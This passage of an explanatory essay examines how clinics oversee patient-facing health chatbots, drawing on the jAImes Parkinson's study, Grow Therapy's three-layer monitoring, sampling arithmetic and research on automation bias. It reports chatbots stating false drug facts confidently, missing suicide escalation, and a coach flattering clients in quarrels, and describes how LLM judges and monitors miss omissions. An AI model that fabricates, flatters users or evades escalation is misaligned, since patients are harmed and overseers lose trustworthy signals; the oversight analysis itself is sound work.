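Both neurologists had more than ten years' experience with movement disorders and no ties to the chatbot's developer or the foundation that runs it. Their independence matters because the developer and the foundation's president are among the study's authors. The developer also wrote the judge's instructions, and so influenced which conversations the neurologists saw.

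### Three ways of failing

Lange and colleagues sorted the critical conversations into three classes. In a knowledge boundary failure, the question goes beyond the chatbot's documents, but the LLM still answers confidently. In a robustness failure, a manipulative, suggestive or ironic message makes the chatbot depart from its intended behaviour. In an escalation failure, the chatbot doesn't follow its emergency procedure, although for jAImes that procedure is only signposting.

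| Class | Flagged conversations | Random sample of "good" conversations | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | 1 | 4 | Stricter rules for using retrieved text, open statements of uncertainty, more documents |
| Robustness | 1 | 0 | New safety instructions, tests with manipulative messages |
| Escalation | 3 | 0 | Audits and realistic tests of the emergency procedure |

In the flagged conversation with a knowledge boundary failure, the chatbot gave false information about a clinical trial and about where its lead researcher worked. The user had given that conversation negative feedback. In the one with a robustness failure, a safety filter cut off an exchange that looked like an attempt to get round the chatbot's rules.

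All three escalation failures involved explicit suicidal thoughts. In two of them, jAImes gave emergency contacts, but the neurologists judged that it didn't follow the procedure closely enough. In the third, someone wrote about suicidal thoughts shortly after receiving a Parkinson's diagnosis, and jAImes offered no crisis line or other direct support.

Nobody at jAImes could have helped this person in time. No human was watching the conversations, and the judge didn't run until the 129 days had ended, so a message sent on the first day would have gone unnoticed for more than four months. Even then, nobody could have phoned the user, because the service was anonymous. The jAImes review could only measure failures and help correct them. A clinic that wants to help patients in time would have to run the judge every few minutes or hours.

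### Four errors in 100 "good" conversations

The neurologists also read 100 conversations drawn at random from the 1,803 that the judge had rated good. Each read 50 of them, and they settled borderline cases together. They found critical errors in four (4%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%), all of them about drugs. The chatbot had:

- recommended memantine inappropriately for dementia in Parkinson's disease
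- misstated how long prolonged-release levodopa works
- recommended amantadine for tremor, although it isn't a first-choice drug for that
- labelled a levodopa/carbidopa product as selegiline, which is a different drug

Four percent of the 1,803 conversations would be about 72, with an interval of 29 to 177. The review of flagged conversations found five. A foundation that read only the flagged conversations might have concluded that serious errors were extremely rare.

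Lange and colleagues don't combine the five critical conversations from the flagged group and the four from the unflagged sample into one rate, because the five come from all 224 flagged conversations and the four from a sample of only 100 of the rest. The review process also differed. One reviewer cut the 224 flagged conversations down to 45 before the neurologists saw any, while the neurologists read all 100 sampled conversations themselves. This may help explain why critical conversations were more common in the unflagged sample (4%) than in the flagged group (2.2%). With numbers this small, the difference could also be chance.

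The judge noticed suicidal thoughts, which any careful reader can see in a transcript, but it missed wrong statements about drugs in otherwise good answers, which a reader can spot only by knowing the pharmacology. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agree moderately or strongly with experts, but that their reliability varies a lot between tasks. Judges can also score fluent text and answers from related models too highly, and they can share the weaknesses of the models they assess. The jAImes judge was separate from the chatbot but came from the same company as the LLM that wrote answers from the documents, so the two models may have shared some errors about drugs, though the study can't show whether they did. One remedy Li and colleagues describe is to give the judge reference material, such as clinical guidelines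 or drug information, to check each answer against.

The procedure has other gaps. The judge rated 232 conversations below good, but the first reviewer read only 224 conversations, so at least eight of the lower-rated ones received no human review and could not have entered the random sample. Because the neurologists read different halves of the sample, the study can't show how often they would have agreed. The monthly share of conversations rated good stayed between 86.1% and 90.3%, but a judge that missed the same kinds of problems every month would also produce steady ratings.

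Despite these weaknesses, the random sample is the best part of the study. Two specialists had to review only 50 short conversations each, and without the sample nobody would have known about the drug errors.

### What carries over to health-data chatbots

People mostly come to jAImes with questions, whereas a health-data chatbot asks the questions and records the answers, so the 4% shouldn't be applied to a chatbot like Ana's. Wrong drug information is less of a risk if the chatbot gives no advice. Because the clinic relies on the answers, omissions are more of a risk. The escalation failures still apply, since patients disclose suicidal thoughts to both kinds of chatbot.

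The same procedure applies here, but reviewers need to see the summary, the transcript and the relevant part of the medical record together. From the summary alone, a nurse can't tell that the "no fever" in Ana's summary is unfounded or why it matters.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how much this kind of evidence helps LLM judges. The study used AI agents that look up results in a simulated medical record and draft orders for drugs and tests. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct runs, each with one planted error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges assessed the correct and faulty versions separately.

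Judges who saw only the task and the agent's final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs, and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. When they saw the agent's actions and the data returned from the record, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs. The rate at which they flagged faulty runs was 81 percentage points higher than for correct runs when the error left the final answer unchanged, and 68 points higher when the error changed the answer. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall result, and it made judges worse at noticing values that the agent had misreported.

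The errors were artificial, the judges were open-weight models and the agents never spoke to a patient. But the main finding hardly depends on these details, because no judge can detect a skipped step in material that doesn't show the steps. The result on reasoning also suggests that reviewers shouldn't rely on a chatbot's explanation of why it recorded something.

The Johns Hopkins pilot of psychiatric intake suggests a simple check for false entries. The form completed after each interview allowed "unclear" or "not addressed" as an answer. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* reports that clinicians chose one of these for half of the scored items, while GPT-4o gave definite answers more often and chose them for only 22%. A program could search the transcript for a passage that supports each definite entry in a patient's record, and send any entry without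 one to a human. This check requires little medical knowledge, and it would catch "no fever" in Ana's record even if she turned out to be well.

The reviewer should then correct the record as well as report the fault, so that the error doesn't spread to later notes.

### From a finding to a tested change

After reviewers find a failure, someone has to identify the cause, change the system and check that the change works without breaking anything else.

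The same bad conversation can have several causes. Ana's chatbot might not ask about fever because the form has no such question, because the LLM skipped it, or because the software wrongly marked it as answered. Adding a question to the form fixes only the first of these. To tell the causes apart, the developer needs the software's internal log as well as the transcript. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a similar practice at the voice-agent company Hippocratic AI. Reviewers there examine transcripts together with escalation logs, incident reports and confirmed safety events, and use the findings to update the safety checks and escalation rules.

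Lange and colleagues strengthened jAImes's crisis procedure on 21 and 22 March 2026, immediately after the analysis found the person who had received no crisis contacts. When they reran that conversation, jAImes responded as intended. As they point out, this confirms only that this one failure is fixed. They had also replaced other parts of the system in the same period, including the LLM that answers from the documents, so the 4% no longer applies to the chatbot now in use.

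One successful repeat is also weak evidence because an LLM can answer the same message differently each time. A stronger test would run the failed conversation many times, along with reworded versions, harmless conversations that mention death, and earlier failures that the new instructions might have brought back.

Re-testing is harder for a chatbot that asks questions. If the corrected version asks Ana for her temperature, her next stored message no longer fits, because it answers a question about sleep. The developer can test the first changed reply on the old transcript, but then needs a simulated patient to continue the conversation.

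*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical handled 107 pieces of feedback over three months on Hyperscribe, its tool for turning recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. One clinician complained that the tool had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The team traced the error to a vague instruction about who was speaking. They rewrote the instruction to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to speech recognition software that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints of this kind then fell sharply.

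Before releasing changes, the team tested new versions on 823 cases, most of them real consultations. Twenty clinicians had spent 919 hours writing and checking the marking criteria. The median score started at 84.0%, stayed between 83% and 84% through three rounds of changes to the instructions and structure, and rose to 94.7% when the team moved to newer LLMs.

Clinicians noticed that the tool had stopped confusing speakers, but the team's early changes barely affected scores on a general test. A clinic that fixes a rare danger needs a test aimed at that danger, because an average over hundreds of ordinary cases can stay flat whether or not the fix works. The study comes largely from the company itself, and voluntary feedback may also become more positive when dissatisfied users stop sending it.

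Users' feedback on safety is an even less reliable guide, although it did lead reviewers to one of the jAImes failures. Stamatis and colleagues counted three Ash conversations as failures because nobody offered crisis resources. In one of them, the user praised the chatbot and wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later, so a reviewer who could see only that conversation would have been misled.

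### Capability-based monitoring

A hospital may use the same LLM in several chatbots, and reviewing each one separately can miss a fault that they share. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising reviews by capability instead. A capability is something the model does in many tasks, such as summarising, extracting facts, translating or applying safety rules. The hospital would pool the errors from every task that depends on the same capability.

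The proposal starts from a difference between LLMs and older medical AI. A program that predicts sepsis, for example, learns from one set of patients and tends to get worse as the hospital's patients change, so staff monitor it for this decline. An LLM isn't trained for a particular ward, and its performance varies with the instructions, the length of the input, how people use it and vendor updates. These can affect many tasks at once.

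Suppose a hospital runs one chatbot for chemotherapy patients like Ana, one for surgical patients like Ruth and one that takes histories before appointments. In a month, reviewers find two summaries from each chatbot that omit a symptom. Each team treats its two cases as bad luck. When the hospital compares all six, it finds that each came from an unusually long conversation in which the patient mentioned the symptom near the beginning. The length is probably the cause, and a fix such as summarising long conversations in parts may help all three chatbots. Kellogg and colleagues give a similar invented example with discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions.

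In the scheme Kellogg and colleagues describe, LLM judges and other automatic measures screen outputs frequently, and humans review what these flag. Humans also have to recalibrate the judges periodically, which the paper calls the need to "audit the auditor". The hospital names someone responsible for finding the causes of faults. It keeps sample inputs from every task to check whether a fault found in one task also occurs in others, and whether the same fix works there. A shared database of errors and solutions would let other hospitals that use the same LLM look for the same fault.

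The paper proposes this method but reports no trial of it, so nobody knows how many faults it would find that separate reviews miss. Pooling also counts every omitted symptom as the same summarising error, though an omission that may matter little in a routine history could be fatal in Ana's case. If the history-taking chatbot handles most conversations and does well, its results could hide a serious problem in the chemotherapy chatbot. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk systems still need individual monitoring, and a chatbot for patients with weakened immune systems is a good candidate. The human review they describe concentrates on flagged cases, so a hospital should add a random sample of unflagged ones, as the jAImes team did.

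### What transcripts can't show

A transcript ends with the conversation, so it doesn't show whether Ana phoned the ward, had an infection or survived. It also doesn't include what a patient decided not to write, or conversations with other chatbots.

Medical records can provide some evidence of harm. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose use of a chatbot seemed to have made their illness worse. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

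According to PsyPost, the search also allowed for misspellings such as "ChatGBT". It produced 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed disagreements until they agreed. Worsened delusions were the most common harm, with 11 cases.

Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that the 38 cases amount to less than 0.1% of the service's patients. That figure may understate the risk among chatbot users, because many of the patients may never have used one. The count also includes only cases in which a patient mentioned the chatbot, a staff member thought it worth recording and the note contained one of the search terms. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the increase over time to greater awareness among the staff who write the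 notes.

The 38 cases are also unsuitable for estimating the risk among the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, because staff have more reason to mention one when something has gone wrong. Even so, the notes also described patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The researchers stress that the study doesn't prove cause and effect. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to ChatGPT more because of the illness. The chatbots were general-purpose ones, not ones that a clinic had supplied to collect health data.

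Records are still a valuable addition because other sources have large gaps. Reiter notes that chatbot companies don't have to report harmful incidents the way makers of medicines and medical devices do, so public databases depend on volunteers who happen to know about them. Most trials he has seen that look for harm use people pretending to be patients.

Olsen and colleagues had notes but no transcripts, so they could see that a patient had got worse but not what the chatbot had written. The jAImes team had transcripts but couldn't see what happened to patients afterwards. A clinic that runs its own chatbot and knows its patients' identities can link conversations to medical records. Each week it could list everyone who died, was admitted or came to the emergency department within, say, seven days of a conversation, and have a clinician read what they had told the chatbot. If Ana arrived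 with a severe infection, the clinician would see her conversation even if no monitor or judge had flagged it.

Knowing the outcome makes a reader judge a conversation more harshly. Ana's "shivery last night" looks like an obvious warning once the reader knows about the infection. The clinic could reduce this effect by mixing in transcripts from similar patients who stayed well and not telling the reader which are which. The method also misses patients who went to a different hospital, and those who became too ill to answer the chatbot and never reached a hospital.

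## How far clinician review can scale

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The journal calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems while caring for patients.

Review protects a patient in danger only if four things are true:

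1. A clinician reads the conversation.
2. The clinician notices the danger.
3. This happens early enough to help.
4. The clinician can do something about it.

As an invented example, suppose that in one year 100 patients tell a clinic's chatbot something that shows they are in danger, and software selects 60 of those conversations for clinicians to read. If clinicians notice the danger in 70% of them, they identify 42 patients. If they read half of those 42 conversations in time, staff can try to reach 21 patients, and if they reach 90% of them, 19 get help. Reading every chatbot conversation would raise that number to about 32, provided clinicians stayed as alert with far more to read. Moving some of the original reading to nights and weekends, so that 95% of it happens in time, would raise the 19 to about 36 with no extra reading. A clinic that knew its own numbers could see where another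 hour of a nurse's time would help most.

### The cost of reading everything

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers its clients an AI coach to talk to between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coach held 352,649 conversations in ten months. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 29,400 hours. A clinician who reads for 1,600 hours a year would read for about 1,330 hours in ten months, so Grow would need about 22 clinicians doing nothing else.

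The five minutes is an assumption. A long conversation would take longer to review, and a two-line exchange much less time. For comparison, clinicians in a simulation took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking.

Twenty-two clinicians is a plausible number for a company with more than 25,000 in its network. If their time cost $60 an hour, reading would add $5 to each conversation. A cheap mass service couldn't afford that, but a cancer ward might consider it worth paying. Reading the transcripts of forty chemotherapy patients like Ana, at three minutes each, would take two hours a night. Scale is therefore a problem for some chatbots but not others, and a small clinic shouldn't use a large company's volume as a reason to skip review.

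Better AI may not make clinician review any faster. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians checked AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the text and found no safety-critical problems, but they saved no time because they had to verify everything they signed. Doctors can even lose time when they use AI drafts to answer patients' messages, because errors and unnecessary details leave them with more editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

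Clinicians do little review when it is an extra task. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and filled in a safety survey for 356 of them (4.7%). They may have read many of the other notes before signing, but nobody recorded what they found.

### What a sample can rule out

A clinic that can't read everything can read a random sample. Let p be the share of conversations with a certain dangerous failure, s the reader's sensitivity and n the number of transcripts read. Each transcript has a probability ps of containing the failure and of the reader noticing it. The chance that n transcripts in a row produce nothing is (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of catching at least one failure is

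1 − (1 − ps)^n

For a failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, this gives:

| Transcripts read | Reader who notices every failure | Reader who notices 30% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 59% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A monthly check of 100 transcripts will therefore usually miss a failure this rare, even with a perfect reader.

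The same reasoning shows how much comfort a clean sample should give. Suppose a perfect reader finds no failures in n transcripts. If the true rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which that probability is below 5%, so the largest rate still possible is the one where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

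p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no failures in 100 transcripts, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a clinic needs to review about 30,000 transcripts and find no failures, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. If reviewers find one failure, the clinic needs about 47,000 transcripts. If they notice only a third of failures, it needs about 90,000, even when they find none.

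A failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 35 failed conversations at Grow's volume, which is a lot for a failure such as telling a suicidal patient how to end their life.

The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Lange and colleagues note that they couldn't check this for jAImes, the Parkinson's chatbot, because its users are anonymous. If 100 patients each write every evening for most of a year, their 30,000 transcripts provide much less information than 30,000 transcripts from different people, because the differences that could make the chatbot fail are mostly between patients.

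Reviewing a random sample of conversations can measure a chatbot's failure rate, but it protects few patients. If a clinic's clinicians read a random 100 of its 10,000 conversations each month, a conversation in which a patient is in danger has a 1% chance of being read.

### Whether readers notice rare dangers

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

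Scult and colleagues use this research to argue against having a clinician review everything. They point out that as a chatbot improves, its reviewer spends less time judging and more time watching for rare errors, which people do poorly. Human review therefore becomes less useful as the chatbot gets safer.

Reading transcripts is only partly comparable to watching radar. A double jump is over in a moment, whereas a transcript stays on the screen and can be read at any pace. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, a low-intensity watch for something rare, from sustained attention, which requires constant active processing. Reading a conversation looks more like sustained attention, so the half hour shouldn't be taken as a limit on how long a nurse can read.

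Newer work suggests that some of the decline has a different cause. People who have gone a long time without seeing a signal may still notice one but demand stronger evidence before they respond. A nurse who has read 200 harmless complaints about being "tired of it all" may notice Daniel's remark that his family would cope better without him but not flag it. Shorter shifts may not be enough to fix this, because she also needs to see real cases often enough to keep expecting them.

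More direct evidence comes from clinicians who check AI-written text. Fox and colleagues, in their paper on LLM judges, collect several results:

| What the clinicians looked for | Share they caught |
|---|---|
| Errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients | About a quarter to a third |
| Missing facts, with the source document alongside | 50.4% |
| Missing words that a reader could spot from the text alone (12 radiologists) | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |

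Of the three, the messages are the most similar to a chatbot's replies, and they had the worst result, in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. The 30% in the table on sampling is based on that result.

In a smaller study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited LLM drafts of others, and told the LLM how to revise its drafts of the rest. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the doctors sometimes trusted them too much. Telling the LLM what to change took less effort than editing by hand but let in more errors.

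Their excess trust is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Training doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six invented cases, consulting ChatGPT if they chose. Half received correct advice, and the other half received advice with serious errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

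Physicians scored an average of 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with the correct advice, according to Patel's coverage of the trial in the newsletter *AI-Rx*. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases. If scores on the other half were the same with either set of advice, the physicians lost about 23 percentage points on the cases where ChatGPT was wrong.

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions more than a course does, but even very experienced clinicians can be misled. In a study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced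 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the results show how strongly radiologists can be misled but are little evidence of how often this happens at work.

*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common in those notes that the reviewers probably expected them and kept looking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

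None of these experiments had clinicians read patients' chatbot conversations to look for danger, so nobody knows the value of s for that job. No study of similar work supports a clinic's assumption that it is close to 1.

### When reviewers disagree

To measure what a reader misses, people must first agree on what counts as a danger. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages, using a shared rubric on which they had been calibrated. Their agreement on the eight rating factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm and highest for replies about ADHD.

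Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent way of working. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. In a clinic, whether a nurse phones Daniel would therefore depend partly on who is reading that evening.

Clinicians can agree much better than this. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had three clinicians from a group of six rate each of 90 simulated conversations. They report agreement of 0.77 between clinicians, and 0.81 between the clinicians' consensus and an LLM judge. All three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75% of cases.

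The form probably explains much of the difference. It had 30 items, many of them close to factual, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety. The clinicians also all worked for the same company, Spring Health, practised together beforehand and received feedback after each batch of 30. The psychiatrists had less information because they rated single replies. The two studies also use different statistics, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. High agreement shows only that readers are consistent, since six colleagues who learned the same form could all overlook the same danger.

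Reviewers also disagree about physical medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers judged whether errors that researchers had inserted into medical answers would change the diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers saw each of 117 answers and agreed on 81 (69.2%). They largely agreed about wrong doses, but disagreed more about overconfident answers and advice to seek more urgent care than necessary. Without the four most disputed types of error, agreement rose to 84%.

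A clinic can borrow the better method by having readers record facts before they give an opinion: whether the patient mentioned tablets, whether the chatbot asked about them, and whether anyone was told. Two nurses will seldom disagree about those facts. If they then disagree about how worried to be about Daniel, someone should phone him, because averaging "fine" and "dangerous" into "slightly concerning" wouldn't help.

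### Reading in time, with the power to act

A team that reads conversations from nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, or 24%. Ruth's message, at 23:40, came outside those hours.

Patients wait longer for review when the software flags conversations faster than staff can read them. Suppose it flags 120 a day and staff can read 100. After 30 days, 600 are waiting, and if staff read them in order of arrival, a newly flagged conversation waits six days. Reading the most urgent first keeps the wait short for patients whom the software rates as urgent, but the rest wait even longer, and some of them will be patients whose urgency it has underestimated.

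A slow review can still help patients who remain in danger for days or longer. Daniel's nurse could still act on a two-day-old warning, and a review a week later could still help a patient who has slowly stopped eating.

Someone who reviews conversations for signs of danger must also be able to act on what they find. For jAImes this was impossible, because no one could identify the users. Elsewhere, the reviewer may be a contractor who reads transcripts with the names removed, and who therefore can't phone the patient and may not even know which hospital to call. Reviewers need either the patient's details or a colleague on duty who has them.

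### Grow Therapy's three layers

Scult and colleagues distinguish "human-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a clinician reviews every output, from "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which clinicians review the doubtful cases and run the system that finds them. Grow chose human-on-the-loop oversight and divided it into three layers, with a different job for clinicians in each.

The first is preventive design. Psychologists wrote instructions that make the chatbot a coach that helps clients practise skills between therapy sessions. It may not diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan, guide someone through a trauma or handle a crisis, and it refers clients to their therapist for these. The company tests each new version on simulated conversations that change direction. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine.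 An LLM judge scores the results, and staff compare its scores with human ratings. Outside specialists also try to make the chatbot break its rules. The company first releases versions that pass to some clients, while the existing version stays in use.

A second LLM checks each message in parallel with the coach. It looks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence and medical emergencies, a wider range than most monitors cover. The system's response depends on how serious the concern is. If a client describes fights at home, it may ask whether they feel safe there. If a client is actively suicidal, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the therapist, who decides when the client can use the coach again. Therapists can read their clients' conversations at any time and can switch the coach off.

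After each conversation, another LLM scores it for empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection, giving priority to safety events. Low-scoring and unusually long conversations are more likely to be selected, and a random sample of unflagged ones serves as a baseline.

The readers noticed that the monitor was interrupting clients who described something like panic and sending them to crisis resources, so the company adjusted the monitor's threshold. They also found that the coach too readily took the client's side in quarrels, because it echoed the client's version more as it retained more of it. The company shortened the coach's memory, and the coach's scores for not flattering the client improved.

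This is a sensible scheme, and it has an advantage over most because each client already has a therapist who knows them and can act. Scult and colleagues also found that clinicians were less likely to see a problem in a low-scoring conversation if it had already triggered the monitor, often because the pause had worked.

Their main figure is harder to interpret. Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. This shows that the scores contain useful information. It doesn't show that the flags catch most of the bad conversations, because that also depends on how many conversations the LLM flags, which Scult and colleagues don't report. If the conversations that clinicians read were typical of their groups, a fourfold difference would mean:

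| Share of all conversations flagged | Share of low-quality conversations that are flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |

So if the LLM flagged one conversation in ten, more than two thirds of the low-quality conversations would go unflagged, and clinicians mostly don't read unflagged conversations. Low quality is also much broader than danger. For example, a coach that flatters a client in a quarrel is doing a poor job, but the client doesn't need an urgent call.

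Scult and colleagues don't report several figures needed to judge how far clinician review can scale. They give no miss rate for the monitor or the scoring LLM, and don't say how many conversations clinicians read, how often the monitor notified a therapist or how soon the therapist responded. They report that adjusting the threshold for panic didn't harm the detection of genuine concerns, but not how many genuine cases they checked. If they checked 30 and the monitor caught them all, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate would still be about 10%, by the rule of three.

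They also don't report what happened to patients. An LLM judged that the client's language had become more positive by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but people can sound more hopeful after a chat without getting better.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They know the system better than outsiders do, and they are open about two of its faults. But they chose what to publish, and a company has a strong reason not to publish its miss rate.

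Their case against reading everything is also incomplete, since they didn't compare the two kinds of oversight. Flagging makes dangerous conversations a larger share of what clinicians read, which should keep them alert. But it may also bias their judgment, because a reader who opens a conversation marked "Safety: Good" has a reason to skim it.

### Blind spots in the triage model

The most serious objection to a scheme like Grow's is that clinicians see mainly what an LLM selects for them, so they tend to miss the problems it misses. In the jAImes study, for instance, the LLM judge rated conversations good, but neurologists found critical errors in 4% of those they sampled.

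Switching to a different LLM may not help. Fox and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a judge from another model family and found that it, like the first, was weak at detecting missing facts. With two judge designs, it scored only 0.55 and 0.68 when a fact was missing from a note, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 when something had been added or altered. Any model that checks one conversation at a time is also likely to miss the slow harm that worries Williams and colleagues.

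The most direct way to find dangers the software missed is to read random samples of unflagged conversations, as Grow and the jAImes team both do. A service of Grow's size that read 20 a day would read about 6,100 in ten months. If readers found no missed dangers, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than about 1 in 2,000 unflagged conversations. If 90% of the service's conversations were unflagged, they could still contain nearly 160 missed dangers, or three times as many if readers noticed only a third of failures. A sample like this would quickly reveal a common type of failure that the software misses, such as wrong drug information, but it could easily fail to reveal a rare and lethal one. As in the study of the chatbot Ash, the readers shouldn't see which conversations the software flagged.

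Planted test cases measure how many dangerous conversations reviewers miss, which a random sample can't. The clinic writes transcripts that contain a known danger and mixes them with real ones. If a nurse flags 15 of 20, her sensitivity is about 75%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The planted cases also make danger less rare in what she reads, which may keep her from becoming too reluctant to flag. Somebody has to intercept her flags on planted cases before they trigger an emergency response.

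The same transcripts can test the LLM, as long as some of the planted dangers are omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. A clinic that planted only wrong statements would therefore overestimate how well the LLM detects danger. Even with omissions included, the test covers only dangers the clinic has thought of.

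Litvak's totals are also a reason to have each conversation read twice, by different models or different people. Two readers who each notice 70% of dangers would together notice 91% if their misses were unrelated (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). In practice both readers tend to miss subtle dangers, so the gain is smaller. It is likely to be largest when the two readers differ. In the planted-error experiment with AI-drafted messages, physicians caught few errors of any kind, but they caught missing information about as often as other errors, while the LLMs were particularly poor at noticing it.

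The rule for combining two readings matters as much as having a second reader. Litvak counted an error if any system found it, and didn't measure false alarms. In their study of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues added a second, more lenient model and a tiebreak to settle disagreements, and the share of notes with a confirmed error rose by only one percentage point. To protect patients, a flag from one reader should be enough to prompt a closer review, and the clinic has to plan for the extra reviews.

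Each of these remedies takes up clinicians' time, so a clinic could also limit the number of conversations to what its staff can review. If three clinicians each read for four hours a day and spend five minutes on each transcript, they can review 144 a day. If 20 of those are random unflagged conversations, they can review 124 flagged ones. If the software flags 10% of conversations, the chatbot can then have 1,240 a day. That is slightly more than Grow's average of about 1,160, so such a limit needn't make a service small. But if the software began to flag 15%, the limit would fall to about 830.

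Limiting the number of patients also carries risk, because those above the limit get a paper form, a phone call next week or nothing, and some of them will be in danger too. A hospital could reserve places for patients like Ana and Ruth and give the old questionnaire to people at lower risk. Companies that earn money from every conversation have less reason to turn anyone away. When there are more flags than staff can review, raising the threshold for a flag costs these companies less than limiting patient numbers, and outsiders can't tell which they have done.

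## Privacy, the duty to act and responsibility

Daniel, who has depression, answers his clinic's weekly questions at 18:30 on a Friday, half an hour after the clinic closes. When the chatbot asks about thoughts of death, he writes that he has counted his tablets and there are enough. The chatbot shows him a crisis number, and the safety monitor sends a flag to the clinic's inbox. A nurse opens it at 8:15 on Monday, nearly 62 hours later.

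To decide whether anyone failed Daniel, we have to ask who knew, who should have known and who had promised to look.

### Who knew and who should have known

No human knew about Daniel's flag until Monday. The clinic installed the monitor to find patients like him, so it would be odd if it could avoid responsibility by not reading the results. It could argue that a flag in an inbox isn't knowledge, since most flags are false, but a doctor who orders a blood test can't excuse a missed leukaemia by saying they hadn't read the result.

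However, if a clinic were treated as knowing everything its monitor flagged, it could avoid blame by switching the monitor off. It has less reason to do so if it is also responsible for what it should have known. This clinic asks people with depression about death every week, so it should expect some to say yes, including on Friday evenings. It needed a plan for those answers with or without a monitor.

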